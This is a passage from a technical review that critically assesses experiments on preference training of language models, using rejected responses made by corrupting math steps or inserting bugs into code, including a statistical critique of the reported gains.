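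|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 54.66% | 31.50% | 76.11% |
| Fine-tuned on GSM8K | 55.43% | 30.71% | 75.60% |
| then DPO, one corrupted copy per step | 58.91% | 35.04% | 76.02% |
| then DPO, three corrupted copies per step | 59.29% | 33.07% | 76.79% |
| Fine-tuned on AQuA | 54.89% | 31.50% | 75.68% |
| then DPO, one corrupted copy per step | 57.70% | 37.40% | 76.88% |

Lahlou and colleagues report relative improvements over the base model of up to 8.47% on GSM8K and 18.73% on AQuA, or 4.6 and 5.9 percentage points. These figures come from the best run for each test. The fine-tuned model is a fairer baseline because it has already been trained on the correct solutions. DPO with one corrupted copy per step improved on that baseline by 3.5 points on GSM8K and 4.3 on AQuA.

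### Sampling error

A score on 1,319 questions would change somewhat with a different 1,319 questions of the same kind. If two models with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ each answer $n$ questions, and their results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

The standard error is 1.9 points for GSM8K and 4.2 points for AQuA, so the gains over fine-tuning are about 1.8 and 1.0 standard errors. Researchers usually want about two before they rule out chance. The run with three corrupted copies per step just reaches that threshold on GSM8K.

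The formula is probably too strict here, because both models answered the same questions and no doubt solved many of the same ones. The standard error of the gain then depends on how many questions only one model solved. The DPO model solved 777 GSM8K problems and the fine-tuned model 731, a difference of 46. Lahlou and colleagues don't report how many problems only one model solved, but if it were 300, with 173 going to the DPO model and 127 to the other, the gain would be $46/\sqrt{300}$, or 2.7 standard errors.

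Training also involves chance, since a new run would draw new digits and might use the examples in a different order. Lahlou and colleagues report no repeated runs. An appendix gives 58.30% for what seems to be the model that scores 58.91% in the main results. They don't explain the difference, which amounts to eight questions. They also chose several settings, including $\beta$ and the number of passes, by comparing accuracy on the GSM8K test set, which tends to inflate the final score.

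The DPO model solved 89 of the 254 AQuA problems. The fine-tuned model solved 78 after three passes through the GSM8K steps, two fewer than the base model, but 85 after only one pass. The DPO model's lead therefore shrinks from 11 problems to four against the better baseline.

The evidence for wider benefits is even weaker. On ARC-Challenge, the DPO model answered five more questions correctly than the fine-tuned model and one fewer than the base model. Lahlou and colleagues also report a 12% relative improvement on LastLetterConcat, where the task is to join the last letters of several words. They say the test has 500 questions, but the scores of 16.67%, 17.34% and 18.67% correspond to 25, 26 and 28 correct answers out of 150. On that count, the DPO model answered three more questions correctly than the base model.

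### Other training data, models and losses

Training on AQuA instead of GSM8K gave similar results. DPO beat fine-tuning by 2.8 points on GSM8K and 5.9 on AQuA, or 1.5 and 1.4 standard errors. This makes it less likely that the gains were an accident of one training set, but it isn't independent confirmation because the base model and test questions were the same.

Lahlou and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B, which solves 38.51% of GSM8K problems without further training. Every version they trained did better. They single out digit corruption as a strong performer, but give the trained models' scores only in a bar chart.

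Three alternatives to DPO did worse on the same digit pairs:

- **IPO**, which aims for a fixed gap between the two log-ratios, reached 56.40% on GSM8K.
- **ORPO**, which combines imitation and preference training in one loss and needs no reference model, reached 55.42%.
- **KTO**, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, reached 54.59%, slightly below the base model.

Training with ORPO most likely left the model almost unchanged. ORPO's best learning rate was $10^{-8}$, 800 times smaller than DPO's, and its score matches the fine-tuned model's to within rounding. The score is therefore weak evidence about the method.

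The format of the training examples mattered more than the choice of loss. When Lahlou and colleagues put three worked examples before each training question, fine-tuning improved slightly, to 55.95%, but DPO fell to 50.11%. They offer no explanation. The method gained 3.5 points in one format but scored below the base model in another, so it needs more testing before anyone can rely on it.

Another variant added the remaining correct steps of the solution after both the chosen and the corrupted step. The theory predicts that a long shared ending makes the chosen response less likely, and accuracy did fall, from 58.30% to 57.01%. But the drop is less than one standard error, and fine-tuning on longer answers also lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. Lahlou and colleagues did not publish the probabilities that would show whether the chosen response became less likely.

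### Steps from weaker models

Lahlou and colleagues compared digit corruption with rejected steps written by Gemma-2B, Llama-7B and the Falcon2 model they had already trained with DPO. They call the version using Falcon2's steps iterative.

| Source of the rejected steps | GSM8K, one per step | GSM8K, three per step | AQuA, one per step | AQuA, three per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step with random digits | 58.91% | 59.29% | 35.04% | 33.07% |
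| Gemma-2B | 53.68% | 51.40% | 29.92% | 35.04% |
| Llama-7B | 56.10% | 54.51% | 30.71% | 29.58% |
| Falcon2 after DPO (iterative) | 55.65% | not reported | 33.46% | not reported |

Lahlou and colleagues got better results from randomising the digits in the reference step than from randomising the digits in a step that a model wrote. Because they altered the models' steps too, the experiment provides little evidence about how blind edits compare with the unaltered mistakes of real models.

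In the second kind of pair, the responses also differ in style, since people wrote the chosen steps and a model worded the rejected ones. An edited copy differs from the original only in its digits, which might explain why the edited copies did better. The choice of settings doesn't explain it, since Lahlou and colleagues tuned $\beta$ and the number of passes on the Llama-7B pairs.

They also tried leaving the digits in Llama-7B's steps unchanged, and concluded that corrupting them was essential. But this result may only mean that rejecting correct steps does harm. A fair test would exclude the correct steps and leave the rest unaltered.

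AQuA is the smaller test, and its scores are unstable enough that a difference of a few points seems to mean very little. Gemma-2B's steps gave the lowest AQuA score of the four sources with one rejected step per correct step but the highest with three, even though the increase lowered the GSM8K score.

These scores don't show what Falcon2 learned from the digit pairs. Nearly every corruption can be spotted by comparing the step with its question, so the model may have become better at copying numbers but not at arithmetic. Lahlou and colleagues report only whether final answers were right and don't sort the remaining mistakes by type.

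### Letting the model choose the error

In *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) describe RISE, a method in which the model being trained inserts errors into its own correct solutions. The model first wrote five solutions to each of about 9,000 problems. One correct and one wrong solution formed an ordinary sampled pair. The researchers then gave the model the correct solution one step at a time and told it to replace a number or symbol, swap two terms or delete one, without saying that it had made a mistake.

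These edits typically changed about ten tokens, and Xu and colleagues discarded those that changed the text too much. They trained with DPO on a mixture of sampled and edited pairs. To keep correct solutions from becoming less likely, they added a small imitation loss that applies when a chosen response's probability falls below its reference value.

Unlike a blind rule, the model has the problem and the earlier steps as input and can select which token to damage. It can leave "48/2" alone and change only the result, so that spotting the error takes arithmetic, which is almost never the case with random digits. The edit is also more likely to be a mistake the model would make. But a prompted edit isn't certain to be wrong. Xu and colleagues argue that almost any change to a mathematical step breaks it, and did not check each edit.

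They trained two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested them on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of 5,000 harder competition problems.

| Training | Qwen2-7B, GSM8K | Qwen2-7B, MATH | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 85.4% | 52.2% | 84.0% | 48.3% |
| Sampled pairs only | 88.3% | 58.2% | 86.8% | 49.9% |
| Edited pairs only | 88.0% | 58.1% | 86.6% | 50.3% |
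| Both | 88.4% | 59.9% | 87.9% | 51.0% |
| Both, without the imitation loss | 88.2% | 59.4% | 87.4% | 50.7% |

Edited pairs alone raised Qwen2-7B's MATH score by 5.9 points, about six standard errors, which is much firmer evidence than the digit results. Sampled pairs did almost exactly as well. The mixture of both scored 1.7 points (1.7 standard errors) higher than sampled pairs alone, but it also contained more pairs. Removing the imitation loss lowered accuracy by half a point or less, so if the chosen responses became less probable, this did little harm to accuracy.

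The advantage of adding edited pairs nearly disappeared with a stronger model. On MATH, Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.36% before training, 75.00% after DPO on sampled pairs and 75.06% with RISE. The two trained models differ by three problems out of 5,000.

The type of error seems to matter little. Prompting Qwen2-7B to introduce an error, without naming a type, led to scores of 88.3% on GSM8K and 59.7% on MATH. When one type of error made up most of the edits, MATH scores ranged from 58.6% to 59.0%, compared with 59.9% for a random mixture. Adding more edited pairs per problem made Qwen2-7B slightly worse.

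Xu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to classify the first error in each wrong MATH solution. Wrong substitutions and missing terms became rarer with RISE but not with sampled pairs alone, which would suggest that the model learned about the errors it was trained on. But GPT-4o was right in only 46 of the 50 cases they checked by hand. At that rate, it would misclassify about 160 of the roughly 2,000 problems that the RISE model failed, almost twice the difference of about 85 problems between the two methods.

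In *SeaPO*, Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025) extended prompted errors beyond mathematics. They asked models to insert factual mistakes, faulty logic or invented information, and trained with KTO. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average of seven scores rose from 64.3 to 68.5 with unspecified errors and to 70.2 with a mixture of the three types, mostly because of better results on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They noticed that invented information often went with shorter answers, so length may have been a superficial cue.

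### What the rejected answers contribute

A gain from DPO may come from the correct answers in the pairs. To check this, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on the same correct solutions without the rejected ones. The model reached 87.8% on GSM8K and 59.1% on MATH, so imitating correct solutions alone accounts for 2.4 of RISE's 3.0-point gain on GSM8K and 6.9 of its 7.7-point gain on MATH. The fine-tuned model also scored a point higher on MATH than a model trained with DPO on edited pairs alone.

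Lahlou and colleagues saw the opposite, with little gain from imitation and more from DPO. One likely reason is that their model imitated human-written solutions, whereas Qwen2-7B imitated its own. Later evidence in this section suggests that models learn more easily from their own correct solutions. Lahlou's team chose the number of fine-tuning passes by testing one to five on the smaller Falcon-7B, so an extra pass of imitation would probably not have closed the gap. But they did not run a control, such as DPO with nonsense as the rejected response, to show whether the errors matter.

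Outside mathematics, imitation lowered Qwen2-7B's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, from 43.9% to 31.1%, while RISE raised it to 47.5%. On ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles, the share of correctly filled cells fell from 21.5% to 12.5% with imitation and rose to 23.2% with RISE. The rejected answers may have helped to preserve these abilities. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) also tentatively suggests that making rejected responses less likely may contribute to DPO's better generalisation. But DPO also keeps the model close to its reference version, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, and this could have the same effect.

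Researchers have also used corrupted answers to train models that judge solutions. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a reward model on worked solutions from experts and used it to improve a language model. If every expert solution counted as good and every machine-written one as bad, the reward model could learn only to recognise expert style. They avoided this by counting machine-written solutions as good when the final answer matched the expert's, and by adding corrupted expert solutions to the bad examples.

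On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B solved 85.8% of problems after training with the best version of this reward, against 70.1% after fine-tuning on the expert solutions. The best version beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine combinations of three models and three datasets. Using the reward model to choose among 16 answers raised accuracy by up to 17.4 points, and it located reasoning errors with up to 86.1% accuracy. These results can't be credited to the corruptions alone, because the bad examples also included machine-written solutions whose final answers differed from the expert's.

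### The case for sampled negatives

At the NeurIPS conference in 2024, Setlur, Garg and colleagues, in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, argued that negatives should come from the model's own attempts and should focus on the step where an attempt goes wrong. They measured the value of a step as the chance of still reaching the right answer after it:

$$Q_i=P(\text{correct final answer}\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_i)$$

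Here $x$ is the problem and $y_1,\dots,y_i$ are the steps so far. The *advantage* of step $i$ is $Q_i-Q_{i-1}$, or how much the step changes the chance of success. They estimated $Q_i$ by having the model finish the solution many times from that point. For each wrong solution, they found the first step with the lowest value and used the solution up to and including that step as the rejected response. The chosen response was a correct solution.

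Setlur and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-2-7B on problems that GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro had written. Ordinary DPO, which pairs whole correct solutions with whole wrong ones, did no better on MATH than fine-tuning, even after they adjusted $\beta$. DPO with the shortened solutions improved accuracy as much as fine-tuning on eight times as much data would have. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions helped as much as doubling the data. Setlur and colleagues suggest that a model can fit its own solutions more easily than a stronger model's, which supports the explanation above for why imitation worked with Qwen2-7B.

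Rejected responses may be more useful when they contain mistakes the model actually makes. Suppose the model makes a certain mistake in 10% of its attempts, and the mistake cuts its chance of success from 80% to 20%. If training replaces the mistake with a good step, accuracy rises by $0.1\times(0.8-0.2)$, or 6 percentage points. A step such as "32/4 = 19" may ruin a solution completely, but a model that writes it once in a million attempts gains almost nothing directly from avoiding it. Edits made without regard to the model's own mistakes can help only if the model generalises from them to mistakes it does make.

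Setlur and colleagues tested no rule-made negatives, so their results don't show that blind edits fail. Part of their argument supports corruption rules. Their best and worst versions of DPO both used the model's own mistakes, and the main difference was that the better version located the error. With a corruption rule, the location is already known, without the many extra solutions that Setlur and colleagues needed to find it. The digit experiment and RISE both compared single steps, and that alone may explain some of their success.

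Setlur and colleagues found that sampled negatives stopped helping on a small path-finding task once fine-tuning had gone on too long. By then the model had memorised the training examples, so its attempts no longer showed which steps it had failed to learn.

Later studies have made the comparison less clear. Unlike Setlur and colleagues, Xu and colleagues got large gains from ordinary whole-solution pairs, but they started from instruction-tuned models and added an imitation loss. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) found that sampled negatives could do harm. They used DPO to further train three models that had already gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics, with each model's own correct solutions as the chosen responses. The scores are averages over seven tests.

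| Model | After reinforcement learning | then DPO with sampled negatives | then DPO with "plausible" negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.43 | 38.86 | 39.89 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.14 | 28.28 | 32.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.53 | 24.01 | 24.77 |

Di and colleagues trained a separate model to write the "plausible" negatives, which are convincing solutions with wrong answers. They gave it a high reward when the final answer was wrong but the format was correct and other models rated the reasoning as sound. Sampled negatives lowered the average score for all three models and plausible ones raised it, but by only 0.2 to 0.6 points. Di and colleagues think the sampled mistakes were too easy to recognise. Most were flaws in reasoning, whereas the plausible solutions more often relied on a wrong fact or theorem. A rule that changes digits cannot produce a wrong fact or theorem of this kind,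 and Di and colleagues did not test such a rule.

Another experiment supports the use of rules. Without the requirement that rejected solutions be wrong, DPO lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average on the mathematics tests from 33.28 to 26.99, whereas the full method raised it to 34.53. The harm from labelling correct answers as rejected can thus outweigh the benefit of good negatives, a risk that using random digits largely avoids.

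None of these studies trains the same model on blind edits, prompted edits and its own mistakes under otherwise equal conditions, so they don't show whether edited or sampled negatives are better in general. They do suggest that correct labels and a known error location matter at least as much as the source of the error.

### Swapped entities, reordered steps and deleted steps

A short literature search found no preference-training experiments whose rejected responses were made by rules that swap entities, reorder steps or delete steps. Such experiments may exist, perhaps under another name such as contrastive learning. RISE comes closest, but it swaps and deletes terms within a calculation without changing the order or number of steps. In a run where most of the edited pairs had a missing term, Qwen2-7B scored 58.7% on MATH, but the training data also included sampled pairs.

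Researchers have used all three kinds of damage to test models. *MAMath-Bench* (2026) contains solutions with missing, repeated and swapped steps, and measures whether groups of cooperating models detect the fault. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) uses a fixed program to remove intermediate steps from GSM8K solutions, then has a model give the final answer. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* prompts a model to swap a name, place or number for a related but wrong one, leaving the tone and sentence structure unchanged.

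These procedures would need some care before being used for training. Swapping two steps harms a solution only if one depends on the other, so *MAMath-Bench* swaps only dependent steps. Deleting a step may leave the solution correct. Even when the missing step was essential, the rejected solution is always shorter, so a model could learn to write longer solutions without learning which steps they need. Swapping steps avoids that problem because both solutions have the same length. The main risk of swapping entities is that the new name makes the sentence unusual as well as false. A rule could reduce this risk by drawing names from the same question, so that each name is the right answer in some pairs and the wrong one in others.

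## Training experiments with bugs inserted into code

Anyone can run code to check whether a rejected response is worse than the correct one, and software testers have long inserted bugs by rule. But few experiments train language models on code with such bugs, and most of those are small or don't separate the effect of the bugs from other effects.

### How a program makes a mutant

Testers insert bugs to measure the quality of their tests, because a test suite that passes a broken program has missed something. A tool that makes rejected responses works in much the same way:

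1. Parse the correct program into a syntax tree, which records whether each piece of text is a comparison, a constant, a function call and so on. This stops the tool from changing a `>` inside a quoted sentence.
2. List every place where a *mutation operator* could apply. An operator is a rule for one kind of change, such as reversing a comparison.
3. Pick a place and an operator, and rewrite that part of the tree.
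4. Run the tests on the new program.
5. Keep the mutant if at least one test fails. Otherwise, go back to step 3.

Step 3 can choose some types of bug more often than others. *What Bugs Do Prolog Students Write?* (2026) describes a tool for the programming language Prolog that picks each type of bug about as often as students make it, based on a manual count of bugs in their submissions.

The following function finds the largest number in a list:

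```python
def largest(xs):
    best = xs[0]
    for x in xs[1:]:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

Suppose there are two tests, which check that the function returns 7 for `[3, 7, 5]` and for `[7, 3, 5]`.

| Operator | Edit | Result for `[3, 7, 5]` | Result for `[7, 3, 5]` | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a comparison | `x > best` → `x < best` | 3 | 3 | Killed |
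| Loosen a comparison | `x > best` → `x >= best` | 7 | 7 | Equivalent |
| Change a constant | `xs[0]` → `xs[1]` | 7 | 5 | Killed by the second test |
| Delete a statement | remove `return best` | `None` | `None` | Killed |

Loosening the comparison makes the function replace its current best with an equal number, which doesn't change the result for any list of whole numbers. Changing the constant creates a real bug, but the first test still passes because the function happens to start from 7.

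Failing a correct test proves that a program does the wrong thing on some input, and prose has no equivalent check. Keeping only killed mutants, those that fail at least one test, therefore gives reliable labels, but it discards bugs that appear only on unusual inputs.

The number of bugs that go undetected depends on the tests. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) reports an audit in which tests that a language model wrote for individual functions killed 25,880 of 27,958 mutants, or 92.6%. The other 2,078 include both equivalent mutants and missed bugs, in unknown proportions.

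### A small comparison on Python exercises

A 2025 student report from a Stanford course describes a simple test of DPO on mutants. The students used MBPP, a set of 974 short Python problems, each with a reference solution and three tests. They wrote 13 mutation rules and, for each problem, made one mutant that failed at least one test. The reference solution was the chosen response and the mutant was the rejected one.

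They also trained a second model to write mutants. They rewarded this generator for programs that failed the tests, stayed close to the original and fooled a *discriminator*, a model that estimates whether code is a correct reference solution. They then used each kind of mutant to train Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and measured *pass@1*, the share of problems solved on the first attempt.

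The students dropped problems with long solutions. An appendix lists 337 problems for training, 38 for validation and 405 for testing. The numbers of solved problems below are calculated from the scores.

| Training | Test pass@1 (405 problems) | Validation pass@1 (38 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.365 (148 solved) | 0.500 (19 solved) |
| Supervised fine-tuning on reference solutions | 0.353 (143) | 0.316 (12) |
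| DPO with rule-made mutants | 0.415 (168) | 0.395 (15) |
| DPO with the generator's mutants | 0.420 (170) | 0.500 (19) |

The model trained with DPO using rule-made mutants solved 20 more test problems than the untrained model, a lead of 1.4 standard errors if the two results are independent. The lead is at least two standard errors if the models' results differ on no more than 100 problems. The students don't report how many problems the results differ on, and they give only one score per method, so the effect of chance in training is unknown.

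The validation score fell instead, from 0.500 to 0.395. That is a difference of four problems, less than one standard error, so it is weak evidence. The validation scores are also less reliable because the students used these 38 problems to choose the settings for DPO. On the test set, the scores for the two kinds of mutant differ by only two problems, so the experiment gives no real reason to prefer the generator.

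Imitating the reference solutions did not help, which suggests that the rejected responses, or some other feature of DPO, produced the gain. The students noticed that lower validation loss did not correspond to better performance, and their explanation amounts to likelihood displacement.

### What the students' mutants looked like

Many of the rule-made mutants have bugs that a model would seldom write. Of the 385 that the students counted, 57 return early from the function, 54 wait for keyboard input, 42 enter an infinite loop and 40 sleep until the test times out. These make up 193 mutants, half the total. Another 93 have a line deleted or commented out. Only nine have a wrong arithmetic operator, a reversed comparison or an off-by-one range.

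The students' program picked among its 13 rules with equal probability, so each would have supplied about 30 mutants if all had worked equally well. But the rule for changing `range` calls can't be applied to code without one, and code with a reversed comparison can still pass three tests. In such cases the program tried another mutation. An endless loop, however, can be added to any function and fails almost any test. Keeping only mutants that failed a test improved the labels but shifted the mix towards crude bugs. A fixed quota for each rule would prevent this.

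The discriminator, a small model, learned to identify most rule-made mutants without running them. On test problems, it gave them an average probability of 0.06 of being reference solutions, compared with 0.18 for the generator's mutants that failed the tests. On training problems, the averages were 0.05 and 0.17. This comparison favours the generator, because the generator had been trained against this discriminator, and the discriminator was first trained on bad code that included rule-made mutants.

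The generator's bugs were harder to spot but not necessarily more useful for training. The students sorted its 385 outputs by hand and found that 154 commented out a line and 103 changed a variable name. One example they show has an extra closing bracket, which stops the program from running. Another 44 outputs were identical to the correct program. If these stayed in the preference data, they had no effect on training, because the DPO gradient is zero when the two responses are the same.

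Learning to avoid sleep calls seems unlikely to help a model solve exercises in which it would hardly ever use one. The gain may have come from the subtler mutants, from greater confidence in answers the model already favoured, or from chance. Training separately on each group of rules would help distinguish these explanations.

### Three kinds of edit to smart contracts

In *RAPO-Sol*, Rongcun Wang, Shi Chen and colleagues (2026) compared different corruption rules on larger models. They worked with Solidity, a language for writing smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. A single missing check in a contract can let anyone withdraw its funds.

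Three models were first fine-tuned on 4,376 Solidity smart contracts and then trained with DPO, using one of three kinds of rejected contract. Surface edits renamed variables or added comments and unused statements, and mostly left the behaviour unchanged. General mutations flipped comparisons, replaced arithmetic operators or swapped neighbouring statements. Solidity-specific edits targeted security, for example by deleting the check that the caller owns the contract or by making a private function public.

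The table shows two scores for each model on 547 unseen tasks. BLEU measures how many short sequences of words or symbols the output shares with the reference contract, from 0 to 100. SolidityScore compares the two contracts using a model's internal representations and has a maximum of 1.

| Rejected contracts | CodeLlama-7B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 31.8 / 0.659 | 28.2 / 0.638 | 38.7 / 0.672 |
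| Surface edits | 31.9 / 0.654 | 29.2 / 0.642 | 37.7 / 0.668 |
| General mutations | 32.2 / 0.652 | 28.5 / 0.634 | 39.0 / 0.663 |
| Solidity-specific edits | 36.4 / 0.693 | 31.6 / 0.677 | 41.3 / 0.707 |

The Solidity-specific edits raised both scores for all three models, while the other two kinds did little. If DPO helped only by making models more confident, any damaged copy should have worked about equally well. The general mutations, one of the two kinds that did little, are close to the standard operators of mutation testing, so those operators may also work poorly if used unchanged.

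The number of edits also mattered. In the main experiment, the researchers altered about a tenth of the places where a Solidity-specific edit could apply. When they altered 70%, every model scored lower on BLEU than it did without DPO. This fits the theoretical argument that rejected responses should not be too easy to recognise.

These scores measure how closely a contract resembles the reference, not whether it works, so a contract missing its ownership check could score almost as high as a correct one. The researchers ran no tests because many contracts depend on files that the dataset lacks. SolidityScore also gives extra weight to visibility keywords and payment operations, which are among the things the Solidity-specific edits change. BLEU has no such weighting and also rose, but both increases could mean that the models learned to reproduce typical keywords without writing safer contracts.

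The labels have the same weakness, because a filter removed empty or visibly broken contracts but did not check that an edit changed the behaviour. Some edits, such as replacing `calldata` with `memory` for an argument that the function only reads, can leave the result unchanged.

### Mutants from a stronger model

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, used a model to edit code and tests to label the edits. They split each correct solution into lines or blocks and asked a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, to edit one piece at a time. Some edits were *mutations*, meant to change what the code does, and others were *refactorings*, meant to preserve it. They then ran the whole program and labeled the edited piece as chosen if the program passed every test, and as rejected otherwise.

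DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B was trained on APPS+ problems, which range from introductory exercises to programming competitions. The scores are pass@1 percentages on unseen APPS+ problems. PPO, a reinforcement learning method, here uses a process reward model trained on the same kind of data.

| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 19.3 | 4.0 | 29.1 |
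| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.1 | 19.9 | 6.8 | 30.0 |
| PPO, edits to lines | 57.4 | 23.4 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| DPO, edits to lines | 60.2 | 24.2 | 8.4 | 36.7 |
| DPO, edits to blocks | 61.9 | 26.4 | 11.8 | 38.8 |

The test set holds about a quarter of the 7,413 problems, so the best version's overall gain of 9.7 points is about six standard errors. The advantages of blocks over lines (1.3 standard errors) and of DPO over PPO on lines (about one) are less certain. Ye and colleagues suggest that many single lines are unimportant and add noise.

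DPO with blocks also raised scores on other tests, from 64.0% to 69.4% on MBPP and from 20.3% to 24.2% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent competition problems. Supervised fine-tuning lowered both scores.

These results are much stronger than those of the student report, but they don't isolate the effect of the mutants. Refactored code that passed the tests was used as chosen responses, so the smaller model also learned from correct code written by DeepSeek-R1. The fine-tuned model in the comparison was trained only on the original solutions. A fair control would be a model fine-tuned on the refactored code without rejected responses.

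Including refactorings also weakens the link between signs of editing and the "rejected" label, as using equivalent mutants as chosen responses does. Each example stops at the edited piece, which avoids the displacement that a long shared ending can cause.

Treating a passed test as proof of correctness requires good tests. In an earlier version of the work, which used MBPP, some edited lines contained errors but still passed all the tests, so the researchers had language models write more tests. Without these, the faulty examples would have entered the data as correct code, whereas a procedure that keeps only killed mutants (edited code that fails a test) would just have discarded them.

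### Balancing mutants with correct programs

A model that judges programs can go wrong in another way if all its training programs have bugs. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied this with reinforcement learning instead of DPO. The models read a Python function and answered that it was either correct or buggy. If they answered that it was buggy, they also had to supply an input that exposed the bug.

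The rejected responses were mutants of MBPP solutions, each changed in a single place, that failed a hidden test. In one example, `(n - 1)` becomes `(n - 2)` in a formula for the terms of an arithmetic progression. Changes of this kind produced 7,358 failing mutants from 726 problems, about ten per problem. This gave the students enough rejected responses from the same dataset without relying on endless loops.

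Half of the training prompts contained a mutant and half contained a correct program. Each correct program appeared as many times as it had mutants. Bottman and Oblomkov also included correct programs in the fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, so that the models would not learn to call every program buggy.

In one run, a model with three billion parameters was trained only on mutants (programs with inserted bugs). After 30 steps, it called every unseen mutant buggy, which would be a perfect score on a test containing only mutants. But it also called every correct program buggy, although it had judged 80% of them correctly before training.

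Balanced data alone did not ensure good judgement, because the reward also mattered. With balanced data and the same reward, the model went to the other extreme and called no mutants buggy after 30 steps, though this rose to 39% after 100 steps. When the researchers made the reward for exposing a bug 2.4 times as large, the model called 93% of mutants buggy but only 45% of correct programs correct.

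DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, so a model can't lower the loss by giving every program the same verdict. But it may learn to treat any sign of editing as a bug. Adding unedited correct programs does not prevent this, because only the wrong programs have been edited.

### What current methods use instead

Recent preference training for code mostly uses rejected responses sampled from a model. The model writes several programs for the same task, and programs that pass more tests are chosen over those that pass fewer. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment*, take rejected responses from failed attempts at debugging. Their method, Target-DPO, was called IterPref in an earlier version of the paper.

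GPT-4o wrote programming tasks with solutions and tests. At first, 36.7% of the solutions passed. The researchers sent each failed program back for correction with its error message, up to five times, which raised the pass rate to 67.5%. In each preference pair, the corrected program was the chosen response and a randomly selected earlier draft was the rejected one. After filtering, 59,302 pairs remained.

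They also changed the DPO loss. In the rejected program, only the lines that differ from the corrected version count, while the whole chosen program does. In the notation used earlier, the rejected response's log-ratio becomes

$$\sum_{t\in D}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})\big]$$

where $D$ is the set of tokens on the differing lines, $y_{l,t}$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{l,<t}$ is the text before it. Training no longer pushes down the lines that the two programs share, which should reduce displacement.

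DeepSeek-Coder-7B averaged 45.5% over nine scores on coding tests both before and after ordinary DPO, and 48.8% after Target-DPO. For CodeQwen1.5-7B, ordinary DPO lowered the average from 49.3% to 47.0%, while Target-DPO raised it to 52.5%. Knowing where the error is seems to have helped, as it did in the mathematics experiments of Setlur and colleagues. Mutants would suit the Target-DPO loss well because the location of the inserted bug is known.

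A brief search found no experiment that compares DPO on mutants with DPO on sampled failures, all else equal. The student report compares two kinds of mutant. Ye's team and Wu's team each use a different source of rejected programs, and neither tests the other's. A fair comparison would use the same model, problems and chosen programs for both sources, and run tests to confirm that every rejected program fails. It would also match the two sources on how much the rejected programs differ from the chosen ones.

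*BugPilot* (2025) offers indirect evidence in favour of natural errors. It describes training models to repair two kinds of bugs: those inserted deliberately, and those a coding agent introduced by accident when it tried to add a feature and broke existing tests. Models trained on the accidental bugs did 2% better with half as many training examples. But the method was supervised fine-tuning with the bugs as problems to solve, not as responses to avoid, and repairing bugs is a different skill from writing code without them.

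### Do mutants resemble real bugs?

The value of mutation testing depends on whether inserted bugs are a good substitute for real ones, so researchers in the field have studied this question for years. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), René Just and colleagues examined 357 real faults in five open-source programs. Test suites that killed more mutants also tended to detect more of the real faults, even after the researchers controlled for how much of the code each suite ran. About 73% of the faults were *coupled* to standard mutants, meaning roughly that the test exposing the fault also killed mutants that the other tests had missed.

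In *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (2024), Bo Wang, Mingda Chen and colleagues compared rule-made mutants with mutants written by language models, using 851 real Java bugs. They checked whether the tests that expose a real bug also catch the mutants. The detection rate was 44.15% for rule-based tools and 76.47% for language models. Results varied widely among the rule-based tools, from 40.1% for PIT to 66.9% for Major. The best combination of model and prompt reached 91.1%.

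Model-written mutants were also more varied. Almost 70% of Major's mutants differed from the original by a single change to the syntax tree, compared with 38% for one of the model-based methods. Major introduced only two kinds of syntax element that the original code lacked, while the most varied model-based methods introduced 49.

The rules produced cleaner data than GPT-4o. About 97.6% of Major's mutants compiled, none were duplicates and 2.0% were equivalent to the original program. For GPT-4o, 76.4% compiled, 7.8% were duplicates and 3.1% were equivalent. Someone building preference data can discard programs that don't compile, so a lower compile rate mostly means having to generate more programs. Equivalent mutants are a bigger problem if the tests are too weak to separate them from real bugs.

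These studies judge how closely inserted bugs resemble real ones by which tests fail, but for preference training the bugs should resemble the model's own mistakes. An endless loop fails every test, including those that expose a real bug, though a model may almost never write such a loop by mistake. The bugs in the Java study also came from human programmers, who may make different mistakes from the model being trained.

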